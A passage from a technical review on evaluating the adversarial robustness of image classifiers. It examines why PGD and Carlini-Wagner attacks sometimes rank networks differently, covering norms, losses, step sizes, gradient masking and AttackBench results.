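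Ning and colleagues report both rho and tau for the eight widths, so their results can be used to test the normal model that converted Linsley and colleagues' rho of 0.71 to a tau of 0.52. The model's formula reproduces each of the eight taus from its rho to within about 0.01. But all eight rhos are above 0.95, so the test is weaker evidence of the formula's accuracy at a rho of 0.71.

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* covers a much larger set of networks, with all 6,466 designs trained separately and in the ordinary way. It tests them with four L-infinity attacks: FGSM, PGD with 40 steps, APGD with 100 steps, and Square Attack. APGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. Square Attack makes random changes and uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. On CIFAR-10, the rankings agreed more closely between different radii of the same attack than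 between different attacks, and the paper concludes that some designs seem more susceptible to particular attacks.

That conclusion needs some care because networks without adversarial training usually lose nearly all their accuracy at a radius of 8/255, so rankings at the larger radii may depend on a few pictures that the networks still classify correctly. The paper also found that the steepness of a network's outputs around a picture predicts the network's rank well at small radii but not at large ones. The PGD formula in the paper pushes pictures towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. If the code does this too, PGD and APGD differ in their objective as well as their step sizes.

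Still, if PGD and closely related attacks do not agree perfectly, a correlation below 1 between PGD and CW is not by itself evidence that one of them has failed. The dataset has no CW scores, so it can't show how much more PGD and CW disagree than PGD and those related attacks do.

### Networks that differ in one training setting

Etmann and colleagues did run the L2 versions of PGD and CW on the same networks, to explain why robust networks have gradients that look more like the picture being classified. To vary robustness, they trained 16 MNIST networks and seven versions of ResNet-50 for ImageNet with a penalty on the gradient of the loss, which makes the loss change more slowly around each training picture. Within each group, the networks differed only in the weight of the penalty, which ranged from 10 to 180,000 on MNIST and from 10,000 to 10 million on ImageNet.

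Etmann and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial examples per network with each of three attacks from Foolbox: CW, an L2 version of the basic iterative method, and a simple attack that computes one gradient and searches along that line. They scored each network by the median L2 distance between the original images and their adversarial examples. On ImageNet, the resemblance between gradients and images clearly increased with this distance under all three attacks. On MNIST, it increased and then levelled off. They conclude that all the attacks lead to the same general behaviour.

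Two scores that always rise when a third quantity rises must rank the networks identically. The ImageNet result therefore suggests that PGD and CW put the seven versions of ResNet-50 in nearly the same order. This reasoning fails for the more robust MNIST networks, where the third quantity stops rising.

This was an easy test, though, because a penalty that grows a thousandfold or more from the first network to the last should produce large differences in robustness. Even the one-gradient attack reproduced the general pattern, although it needed larger changes than the others. Attacks that agree on such a series can still disagree about networks with different architectures, which may differ in how curved their decision boundaries are or how useful their gradients are to an attack.

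There is some direct evidence that these boundaries were fairly simple. Etmann and colleagues compared CW distances with an estimate that treats the network as linear around the original picture:

$$\tilde{d}(x) = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{Z(x)_y - Z(x)_j}{\|\nabla Z(x)_y - \nabla Z(x)_j\|_2},$$

where $y$ is the label the network returns. For the two-pixel classifier this gives 2/5 = 0.4, the exact distance. On 1,000 pictures each for one ImageNet network and one MNIST network, the estimate correlated closely with the CW distance. PGD and CW agree on any linear classifier, so they should also agree well on networks where a linear estimate works this well. This correlation is across pictures within one network, however, and doesn't measure how the attacks rank different networks.

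### Eighteen ImageNet networks in two norms

Su and colleagues compared architectures rather than training settings. They attacked 18 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to the much more accurate NASNet, using CW in L2 and iterative FGSM (also called the basic iterative method) in L-infinity. They chose the target class at random for both attacks, and used binary search to set the radius for iterative FGSM and the constant $c$ for CW. Both attacks succeeded almost every time, so failed attacks cannot have distorted the distances much.

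The main result was that more accurate networks needed smaller changes under both attacks. Su and colleagues fitted curves to six networks on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other network beat them on both accuracy and robustness. With $E$ for the share of pictures a network gets wrong, the curves are

$$d_\infty = 0.029 \ln E + 0.062, \qquad d_2 = (1.1 \ln E + 2.1) \times 10^{-5},$$

where $d_2$ is the L2 distance divided by the number of pixels. According to these curves, halving the error from 40% to 20% reduces the L-infinity distance by 57% and the L2 distance by 70%.

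Each network's average left out the pictures it misclassified, so the averages for more accurate networks included harder pictures, which alone could make those networks look less robust. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 327 pictures that all 18 networks classified correctly. With the new curves, the same halving of the error reduces the two distances by 65% and 69%, so the trend remains and the two attacks agree more closely.

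*On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) cites these results as evidence that the trend is not sensitive to the attack. That is a fair reading of the trend, but the frontier curves provide almost no evidence about whether the attacks rank networks alike. Of any two networks on a frontier, the more accurate one must be less robust, because otherwise it would beat the other on both measures. If the same six networks are on the frontier under both attacks, the attacks must therefore rank those six identically, however they rank the other twelve.

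In the plots of all 18 networks, the two attacks seem to agree on large differences in robustness. Su and colleagues found that networks from the same family had similar robustness, and that a small MobileNet was among the more vulnerable by every measure. When aimed at the least likely class, both attacks ranked AlexNet the most robust of the frontier networks and NASNet the least. Agreement on the order within a family is less certain. Deeper DenseNets, ResNets and Inception networks were slightly more robust than shallower ones, but Su and colleagues report this only for L-infinity distance.

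Dividing L2 distances by the number of pixels, which is meant to make networks with different input sizes comparable, could also have changed the CW ranking. A 336 × 336 picture has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 224 × 224 one, but a change of the same typical size per pixel is only 1.5 times as long in L2. After the division, the network with larger pictures therefore scores a third lower. This applies if the distances are plain lengths, as the paper describes them. If they are squared lengths, the division is correct. The L-infinity distances don't have this problem, so the division cannot explain the whole trend.

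Five years later, Linsley and colleagues found the opposite trend, with more accurate networks needing larger changes. The choice of attack probably doesn't explain the difference, because PGD-like attacks and CW roughly agreed in both studies. The newer survey includes many architectures that did not exist in 2018, such as vision transformers. Su and colleagues also removed misclassified pictures and divided scores by the number of pixels, while Linsley and colleagues' published procedure does neither. Both steps favour less accurate networks with small inputs.

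CW can also give a misleading ranking if researchers use the wrong score. With the confidence parameter $\kappa$ set to 40, CW almost never succeeded against the small MobileNet, which would make the network look extremely robust. Judged by distance at $\kappa = 0$, however, MobileNet was one of the most vulnerable networks. Su and colleagues explain that the range of the logits differs between networks, so a lead of 40 for the target's logit is much harder to reach in some than in others. They advise against using success rates at large $\kappa$ to measure robustness.

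### The comparisons side by side

"Calculated" marks coefficients worked out from published scores.

| Comparison | Networks | Training | Norm | Images per network | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues: PGD and CW | 100 for ImageNet | ready-made, varied | L2 for both | 100 for CW | rho 0.71 |
| Ning and colleagues: PGD and CW | 200 designs for CIFAR-10 | against PGD, shared weights | L-infinity for PGD, L2 for CW | 500 for CW | in a figure only |
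| Ning and colleagues: DeepFool and iterative method | the same 200 | the same | L-infinity for both | 10,000 | tau 0.724 |
| Ning and colleagues: DeepFool and iterative method | the same 200 | the same | L-infinity for DeepFool, L2 for iterative method | 10,000 | tau 0.644 |
| Ning and colleagues: PGD and iterative method | 9 for CIFAR-10 | against PGD, separate weights | L-infinity for both | 10,000 | tau 0.84 (calculated) |
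| Ning and colleagues: PGD and DeepFool | the same 9 | the same | L-infinity for both | 10,000 | tau 0.69 (calculated) |
| Etmann and colleagues: iterative method and CW | 16 for MNIST, 7 for ImageNet | gradient penalty of varying weight | L2 for both | 1,000 | none given |
| Su and colleagues: iterative method and CW | 18 for ImageNet | ready-made | L-infinity for iterative method, L2 for CW | up to 1,000 | none given |
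| *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*: FGSM, PGD, APGD and Square Attack | 6,466 for CIFAR-10 | ordinary | L-infinity for all | 10,000 | in a figure only, without CW |

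## Why do the two attacks sometimes order networks differently?

PGD and the CW attack can rank two networks in opposite orders even if both attacks find the smallest possible changes. Suppose five test pictures have minimum L2 distances of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on network A, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 on network B. A researcher who runs CW and reports the median gets 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so B looks more robust. The mean is also higher for B, at 0.56 compared with 0.50 for A. But a researcher who runs PGD at a radius of 0.25 finds that A resists the attack on all five pictures and B on only three.

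Both researchers are right. Network A has the higher robust accuracy at radii from 0.1 up to 0.4, and network B has it from 0.5 up to 1.0. The disagreement comes from the score, not from the attacks. Differences in the norm, the loss, the number of steps and the usefulness of the gradients can also reverse a ranking, and a single table often contains several of these differences.

### Robustness curves that cross

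Dong, Fu and colleagues report a real pair of networks like A and B in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*. They attacked eight CIFAR-10 networks with the L-infinity version of the basic iterative method, which they used in place of PGD because the two often give similar results. One network, which adds random noise to its own calculations and averages the predictions, had a median distance of 0.018 and an accuracy of 23.5% at a radius of 8/255. Another, trained with a provable defence, had a smaller median distance, 0.016, but a higher accuracy, 34.3%. On unchanged pictures, the noisy network is right 86.1% of the time and the other 66.3%. The noisy network's curve therefore starts about 20 points higher but falls much faster.

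This was the only pair that the two scores ordered differently. Kendall's tau between the scores, calculated from the published numbers, is 0.89. But the eight networks were easy to tell apart because they ranged from an undefended network with 0% accuracy under attack to an adversarially trained one with 56.8%. The two scores would probably order a larger share of pairs differently if the networks were more similar.

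The curves of the two most robust networks in the benchmark also cross. TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a different loss, was more robust than standard adversarial training at a radius of 0.05 but less robust at 0.15. This may not matter in practice, because 0.15 is nearly five times the usual radius. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found two CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes that are only 0.27 apart in L-infinity. The picture halfway between them is within 0.15 of both, so no classifier can be robust on both pictures at that radius.

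Risse and colleagues also found crossings at much smaller radii. They ran L-infinity PGD on five small CIFAR-10 networks that differed in how they were trained. Here are their results, converted from error rates to robust accuracy:

| Training method | Radius 1/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Margin penalty with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
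| Provable defence | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalty for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at a radius of 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Four of the six pairs of defended networks change order between these radii, so the two rankings have a Kendall's tau of −0.33 even though the attack and the norm are the same.

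Testing a few more radii doesn't guarantee a stable order. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of radii with none in common, there are two classifiers and a dataset such that one classifier is more robust at every radius on the first list and the other is more robust at every radius on the second. They recommend publishing the whole curve. They checked 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 reported results at only one radius.

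### CW in L2 against PGD in L-infinity

Many researchers, including Ning and colleagues and Su and colleagues, run CW in L2 and PGD in L-infinity, so a reversal in their rankings may come from the difference in norm. Risse and colleagues found a reversal with this setup. Under PGD at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, a network trained with a margin penalty for L2 ranked as more robust than one trained with a penalty for several norms. Under CW at an L2 radius of 0.1, the order was reversed. Both radii are common in the literature, so a paper could easily report these results as a disagreement between the attacks. Running PGD in L2 as well would show how much of the reversal came from the norm.

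Linear classifiers show why the norm can matter so much. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, every picture's distances to the boundary in the two norms are related by

$$d_\infty = \frac{\|w\|_2}{\|w\|_1}\, d_2,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Switching norms therefore stretches or shrinks the classifier's whole robustness curve by one factor, but the factor differs between classifiers. It is 5/7 for the two-pixel classifier with weights (3, 4) and 1 for the classifier with weights (0, 5.5), which is why their order reversed between the norms. With the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, the factor can be anywhere from 1, if all the weight is on one number, down to about 0.018, if the weight is spread evenly. Two linear classifiers with identical L2 distances could thus differ by a factor of 55 in L-infinity.

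Real networks don't usually differ this much. In tests by Risse and colleagues, a network trained with a margin penalty for L-infinity was more robust in both norms than one trained with the same kind of penalty for L2. Dong and colleagues also found that networks trained against L-infinity attacks were comparatively robust in L2. A mismatch of norms is therefore most likely to reverse the order of networks that have similar scores or were trained for different norms.

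A fair comparison would use the same norm and the same score for both attacks. In the appendix to their benchmark, Dong and colleagues plot L2 accuracy curves for both CW and the basic iterative method on the same networks. They ran the iterative method for 20 steps at each radius and CW for 100 steps, with a binary search for $c$. They don't calculate a rank correlation from the curves. Their 100 steps for CW are also a tenth of what Carlini and Wagner needed to come close to their best results.

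### Cross-entropy against the margin loss

PGD normally uses cross-entropy as its loss, while CW uses the difference between logits. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) isolated the effect of the loss by running PGD with each one on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, using 100 steps and five restarts. With the version of PGD that most often worked best, average robust accuracy was 54.84% for cross-entropy and 50.42% for the logit difference.

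The drop in accuracy must have varied between networks, since a uniform drop of 4.4 points would have left the ranking unchanged. On more than half of the 43 networks, even AutoAttack, which is generally stronger than PGD with either loss, gave an accuracy within 4.4 points of the cross-entropy result. The margin loss can hardly have lowered the accuracy of these networks by more than that, so accuracy on some of the others must have dropped much more.

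PGD with cross-entropy can give a misleading ranking, as it did for two CIFAR-10 networks in the study. A ResNet-18 kept an accuracy of 78.94% under this attack, barely below its 81.30% on unchanged pictures, while a TRADES network kept only 55.21% at the same radius. AutoAttack reversed the order, with 40.22% for the ResNet-18 and 53.08% for the TRADES network. Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry in the ResNet-18's gradient was exactly zero. Dividing its logits by a constant, which changes none of its predicted labels, made PGD far more effective.

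The two-pixel classifier shows how large logits can produce zero gradients. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is

$$F_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^m}$$

when the correct class leads by a margin of $m$. For a margin of 2, this probability is about 0.12. If all the logits are multiplied by 10, the margin becomes 20 and the probability falls to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. If they are multiplied by 100, it falls to about $10^{-87}$, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in. The gradient of the margin loss, by contrast, becomes 100 times larger, and PGD takes the same steps as before because it ignores the gradient's length.

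The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme scaling could defeat it too. Croce and Hein therefore propose a ratio of logit differences as a loss:

$$L_{\text{ratio}} = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}},$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. In the same PGD test, this loss gave an average accuracy of 50.47%, almost the same as the margin loss. On individual networks, however, the margin loss was up to 21% worse and never more than 5% better.

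Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between the losses on networks trained to resist L2 attacks, though they tested just six. The original CW attack works in L2, so if PGD is also run in L2 and the two attacks disagree, their different losses may be a less likely cause than they would be in L-infinity, unless a network has very large logits.

### A reversal among four CIFAR-10 networks

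Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, publish a table in which PGD and an attack labelled "CW-20" rank four networks very differently. They trained all four against seven-step PGD and then tested them with 20 steps of each attack:

| Network | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | PGD-20 | Rank | CW-20 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 76.10% | 45.41% | 1 | 46.39% | 1 |
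| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 85.85% | 44.45% | 2 | 26.58% | 4 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 82.97% | 44.42% | 3 | 30.24% | 3 |
| ResNet-20 | 76.67% | 43.12% | 4 | 39.78% | 2 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 8, so rho is 1 − (6 × 8)/(4 × 15) = 0.2. The attacks agree on the three pairs that include EfficientNet and disagree on the other three, so tau is 0.

The PGD ranking is very uncertain, because the four networks' scores span only 2.3 points. Wide ResNet and MobileNet-V2 differ by 0.03 points, or three of the 10,000 test images. When Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 with five different batch sizes, its PGD-20 accuracy varied by 2.6 points, more than the range across the four architectures. Even switching from PGD to the basic iterative method changes the order, putting Wide ResNet first with 45.60%.

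The CW-20 scores span almost 20 points, compared with 1.8 points across the five batch sizes. These differences are too large to be training noise, but their meaning depends on what CW-20 is.

#### Is CW-20 margin-loss PGD?

Huang and colleagues never define CW-20. By the usual convention it would mean 20 steps of margin-loss PGD, and the table's caption gives a radius of 8/255, but some of their results don't fit that reading. When they used a mild filter to remove the finest detail from the pictures, ResNet-20's accuracy rose from 39.78% to 61.06% under CW-20, but only from 43.12% to 43.76% under PGD-20. The filter should affect two versions of PGD with the same radius similarly. It could well affect the original CW attack as it did CW-20, because the original attack keeps its changes as small as possible and ends just past the decision boundary, where a slight alteration can restore the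 correct label.

Margin-loss PGD also makes it hard to explain the Wide ResNet result, where accuracy was 18 points lower under CW-20 than under PGD-20. Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, and even AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by less than one point more than PGD with cross-entropy did. Changing only the loss is unlikely to have had a much larger effect on a similar network.

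CW-20 was therefore probably the original L2 attack, or something close to it, stopped after 20 steps. If so, the attack had no radius, and the 26.58% for Wide ResNet is the share of pictures on which it failed to find an adversarial example at any distance. A longer search should bring that share close to zero for all four networks. The score after 20 steps would therefore depend on the constant $c$ and the scale of the logits, which affect how fast CW makes progress, as well as on the distance to the boundary. CW-20 ranks the four networks in the opposite order to their accuracy on unchanged pictures. That could happen if the more accurate networks have steeper logits, but Huang and colleagues don't report the logits.

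The two attacks also order networks differently when the PGD scores are not close. Huang and colleagues tested seven versions of ResNet-20 trained with different ways of altering the training images, and six that differ in numerical precision or in a filter on their weights. Calculated from their tables, tau between PGD-20 and CW-20 is 0.43 for the seven and 0.33 for the six. For example, storing a network's weights with 4 bits instead of 32 lowered its PGD-20 accuracy from 43.12% to 38.75% but raised its CW-20 accuracy from 39.78% to 43.81%. These tables show that PGD-20 and CW-20 measure different things, but they are weak evidence that a full CW attack would disagree with PGD, because we don't know the settings of CW-20.

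### Too few steps

A network that is only slow to attack can look robust if the attack is short. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, measured this effect with targeted CW attacks on MNIST. A binarized network restricts most of its weights and internal signals to +1 and −1. After 100 steps, the largest binarized network still had 22% accuracy, and a version with adversarial training had 29%. Nearly all the networks with ordinary precision had already fallen to zero.

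Adversarial training helped the binarized network considerably against attacks of 10 to 100 steps, but at 1,000 steps the accuracy was 19% with or without it. A researcher who stopped at 100 steps would have ranked the adversarially trained version higher. However, Galloway and colleagues report that the 1,000-step attacks took about 100 times as long as training the networks without adversarial training.

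The binarized networks still looked more robust than the ordinary ones after 1,000 steps, but that lead is suspect too. CW doesn't limit how much it can change a picture, so it should be able to fool any network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists failure to reach 100% success at unlimited distance as a sign that an attack isn't working properly. The remaining 19% is therefore more likely due to CW working poorly on binarized networks than to their robustness.

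When many attacks fail, accuracy and distance can give opposite rankings, even if both come from the same CW run. Galloway and colleagues also tested binarized networks that draw some of their weights at random every time they classify a picture. These are the results after 100 steps:

| Filters in the first layer | Accuracy under CW | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 71% | 1.9 |
| 128 | 57% | 3.0 |
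| 256 | 46% | 3.5 |

The smallest network looks the most robust by accuracy and the least robust by distance. This would happen if the mean distance included only successful attacks, because an attack that succeeds on just the easiest pictures needs only small changes. Counting each failure as a distance of zero could have the same effect.

For PGD, the size of the steps can matter more than their number. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few steps for most step sizes, so a long PGD attack isn't necessarily a strong one. In their results, changing only the step size reversed the order of two CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 steps and five restarts in both attacks. With steps of a quarter of the radius, one defended network had an accuracy of 60.61%, and a pre-trained and adversarially trained network had 57.13%. With steps of twice the radius, the first network had 54.96% and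 the second had 57.88%. Steps this large make PGD resemble a random search, which Croce and Hein found can work better than small steps when a network's gradients are misleading.

### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation, an early defence that can make a network's logits about 100 times larger, is the classic case of CW succeeding where earlier attacks failed. The defence's inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

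In distilled networks, as in the scaled two-pixel example, the gradients of the probabilities and of the cross-entropy loss usually round to zero. Attacks that rely on these gradients can't tell which way to change the picture, even though adversarial examples are still nearby. CW avoids the rounding because it uses the logits, and its search for $c$ adjusts to their scale. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every picture they tried on distilled networks.

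Carlini and Wagner confirmed the explanation by repairing an older attack called L-BFGS, which also minimises a sum of distance and loss. It failed on distilled networks with cross-entropy, but worked once they replaced the loss with their own function of the logits. Dividing the logits by the constant used in training would also have solved the problem. But the same division did not fix FGSM, and they say they can't explain why. So rounding accounts for most of the failures, but perhaps not all.

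Distillation increased the distances that CW found. With random target classes, the mean distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. CW and an attack that fails on zero gradients would therefore both rank the distilled network above the ordinary one. They would be more likely to disagree if the comparison included an adversarially trained network. The attack that fails on zero gradients would make the distilled network look nearly impossible to fool, whereas a distilled MNIST network ranked last under CW when Brendel and colleagues compared three networks.

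Binarized networks can mask their gradients in a similar way. Galloway and colleagues found that a binarized network's logits were about four times larger than usual, an effect they compare to distillation. In an FGSM test at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, their largest binarized network was 78% accurate. A version with a learned factor that shrinks the internal signals was only 16% accurate, about the same as an ordinary network at 17%.

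#### Masking that affects both attacks

Using the logits doesn't help CW if their gradients are useless as well. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can cause this. It can include an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It can behave randomly, so the gradient changes each time the attack computes it. Or it can repeat a calculation so many times that the gradient becomes extremely small or large. PGD and CW both follow gradients, so any of these can stop both attacks.

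Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on such gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. They used PGD for L-infinity and the CW formulation for L2, with 100 to 10,000 steps. The main improvement was in the gradients they gave the attacks:

- For an operation with no useful derivative, they ran the network normally but replaced the operation with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If a defence only cleans up the picture slightly, the approximation can be as simple as leaving the picture unchanged.
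- For a random defence, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.
- For a long repeated calculation, they searched over a different set of variables, chosen so that the gradient did not have to pass through the repetition.

One defence, which turned each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, had 0% accuracy under the improved attack when used without adversarial training. Standard adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on gradient masking, kept 47% accuracy at the same L-infinity radius. Athalye and colleagues conclude that using an iterative attack matters much more than which optimiser it uses. This is a reason to expect PGD and CW to agree more closely once both have useful gradients.

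Before such repairs, the two attacks can agree on a wrong ranking. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network whose output jumps abruptly as the picture changes. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, and an improved PGD attack with cross-entropy lowered it to 32.38%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 8.0% on 500 pictures. Athalye and colleagues consider it another warning sign when an attack without gradients beats one that uses them. CW also needs gradients, so agreement between CW and PGD on such a network would be weak evidence that either score is right.

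The randomized binarized networks may have the same problem. The smallest one still had an accuracy of 38% after 1,000 steps of CW, twice that of the binarized networks with fixed weights. Galloway and colleagues attribute this to the random weights, which mean that CW attacks a different network at every step. Averaging the gradients over many draws of the weights would give CW a steadier direction and might remove much of that advantage.

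## Which ranking is closer to the truth when they disagree?

If PGD and CW return different distances for the same picture in the same norm, the smaller one is closer to the truth, because both are upper bounds on the minimum distance. A tester can combine attacks by keeping the best result for each picture:

$$\hat{d}(x_i) = \min_a d_a(x_i),$$

where $d_a(x_i)$ is the distance that attack $a$ found for picture $i$, or infinity if the attack failed.

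This minimum can overturn a ranking on which both attacks agree. Here are invented distances for two networks and three pictures:

| Network | Attack | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | PGD | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| A | CW | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| A | smaller of the two | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| B | PGD | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| B | CW | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
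| B | smaller of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 |

Both attacks put A first, but each does badly on a different picture of A. Once the tester combines them, B comes out ahead.

More accurate distances usually give a more accurate ranking, but not always. Suppose the true distances are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, and PGD finds 0.7 and 0.6, which gives the right order because both errors are 0.2. If CW then finds 0.5 on A and nothing better on B, the combined scores are 0.5 and 0.6, and the order is wrong even though A's score is now exact. The remedy is to attack B harder, since going back to the PGD scores would only hide the problem.

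### How close do PGD and CW come to the best known distance?

Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations, 42 of which work in L2, for AttackBench, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. They attacked five CIFAR-10 networks on the whole test set and four ImageNet networks on 5,000 images. For each image, they treated the smallest distance that any implementation had found in a given norm as the best estimate of the true minimum, and they measured the attacks against it.

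Each attack could run the network at most 2,000 times per picture, counting forward passes (which compute the logits) and backward passes (which compute gradients) separately. That allows about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. For PGD, Cinà and colleagues divided these steps among ten radii. They started at an L2 radius of 1, halved it after a success or doubled it after a failure until they had one success and one failure, and then ran a binary search. CW had to fit its whole search for $c$ into the same 2,000 passes, far fewer than its traditional settings use. The benchmark therefore compares the attacks under the same limit on passes, and CW might do better with its traditional number.

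The score, which they call optimality, compares areas under the robust-accuracy curve. Let $\rho$ be the network's accuracy on unchanged pictures and $\epsilon_0$ the radius at which the combined attacks fool it on every picture. If $S_a$ is the area under the curve for attack $a$ between 0 and $\epsilon_0$, and $S_{\text{best}}$ is the area for the combined attacks, then

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - S_a}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - S_{\text{best}}}.$$

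An attack that always matches the best known distance scores 1, and one that finds nothing scores 0. On a network with 90% accuracy, a best area of 0.5 and an area of 0.7 for the attack being tested, the attack scores (1.8 − 0.7)/(1.8 − 0.5) = 0.85 with $\epsilon_0 = 2$, but (0.9 − 0.7)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5 with $\epsilon_0 = 1$. It overestimates the mean distance by 40% in both cases. A higher score means a smaller mean distance on a single network, but scores on different networks don't show on which one the attack overestimates the distance more.

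The table gives the L2 results on CIFAR-10 in percent, with means calculated from the published scores. Five of the columns show results for an undefended network, one with a certified defence, one with adversarial training meant to work against unseen attacks, one that obfuscates its gradients, and one with adversarial training on augmented data. AdvLib, ART, CleverHans and DeepRobust are software libraries, like Foolbox and Torchattacks. The last column gives the attack's lowest success rate across the five networks, counting a wrong label at any distance as a success.

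| Attack and source | Undefended | Certified | Unseen attacks | Obfuscated | Augmented data | Mean | Lowest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 | 100 |
| APGD, original | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 | 100 |
| Basic iterative method, Foolbox | 97.4 | 71.5 | 95.0 | 82.2 | 95.3 | 88.3 | 99.8 |
| PGD, Torchattacks | 93.9 | 68.9 | 77.1 | 80.3 | 94.9 | 83.0 | 99.4 |
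| PGD, ART | 96.1 | 63.9 | 86.6 | 72.3 | 93.3 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| PGD, Foolbox | 93.6 | 60.6 | 87.3 | 70.6 | 86.4 | 79.7 | 99.7 |
| PGD, DeepRobust | 51.4 | 62.7 | 45.2 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 58.7 | 9.5 |
| PGD, AdvLib | 78.5 | 19.5 | 75.9 | 70.1 | 29.4 | 54.7 | 99.3 |
| CW, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 | 88.1 |
| CW, Foolbox | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 | 99.3 |
| CW, CleverHans | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 | 59.8 |
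| CW, ART | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 36.9 |
| CW, Torchattacks | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 51.4 |

By mean score, the best PGD implementation ranks 13th of the 42 and the best CW implementation 15th. They differ by 1.2 points, while the spread among implementations of the same attack is 28 points for PGD and 17 for CW. At this budget, the choice of implementation affects the score much more than the choice between PGD and CW.

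Foolbox allows the fairest comparison because both of its attacks succeeded on more than 99% of the pictures for every network. Its PGD attack found smaller distances on average for the certified, unseen-attacks and obfuscated networks, and its CW attack did for the other two. So if the two attacks disagreed on the order of the unseen-attacks and augmented-data networks, neither ranking would deserve more trust, because PGD is closer to the truth for the first network and CW for the second.

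No version of PGD or CW scores above 68.9% on the certified network, while DDN reaches 88.7%. Rankings based on PGD and CW could therefore easily agree and still place this network too high.

Optimality scores need some caution for implementations that often failed. On the undefended network, the Torchattacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass, so it can't have changed any picture, and its 5.2% success rate must come from pictures the network already got wrong. The formula gives such an attack a score of 0, but the published score is 66.2%. The low success rates of several CW implementations may therefore be a better sign of trouble than their optimality scores.

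On ImageNet, DDN again leads in L2 with 98.6%, the basic iterative method is third with 97.3%, and CW isn't in the top five. On CIFAR-10 in L-infinity, PGD is in the top five with 93.2%, while CW's separate L-infinity version is in the bottom five with 62.5%.

### Why do implementations of one attack differ so much?

Some differences come from how an implementation uses its passes. ART's APGD uses five random starts instead of the original's one, so it can run out of passes before trying the smaller radii. Its mean L2 score on CIFAR-10 is 71.5%, against 92.9% for the original. ART's CW computes the gradients of the two logits in its loss separately, and on the undefended network it used 1,524 of its 1,999 passes for gradients. Torchattacks' CW leaves out the search for $c$, which probably helps explain why it has the lowest mean of the five.

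Other differences come from defaults that users might not notice. On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues found L2 scores of 95.9% for AdvLib's APGD and 36.2% for the original implementation. AdvLib uses the ratio of logit differences as its loss, while the original used cross-entropy. The loss may not explain the whole gap, since the basic iterative method, which normally uses cross-entropy, also did very well in the same test.

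The benchmark records the closest adversarial example found at any point in a run, but many implementations return only the last image. Users who call these implementations directly may therefore get larger distances than the benchmark scores imply.

Jérôme Rony helped develop DDN as well as AttackBench and AdvLib, so readers might doubt DDN's first place. But APGD, by Croce and Hein, has the same mean score, and AdvLib's PGD has the lowest mean of the five PGD implementations. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a follow-up from December 2025, repeats the findings without newer scores and describes an online leaderboard that grows as people submit results for new attacks.

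### Can a stronger attack settle the order?

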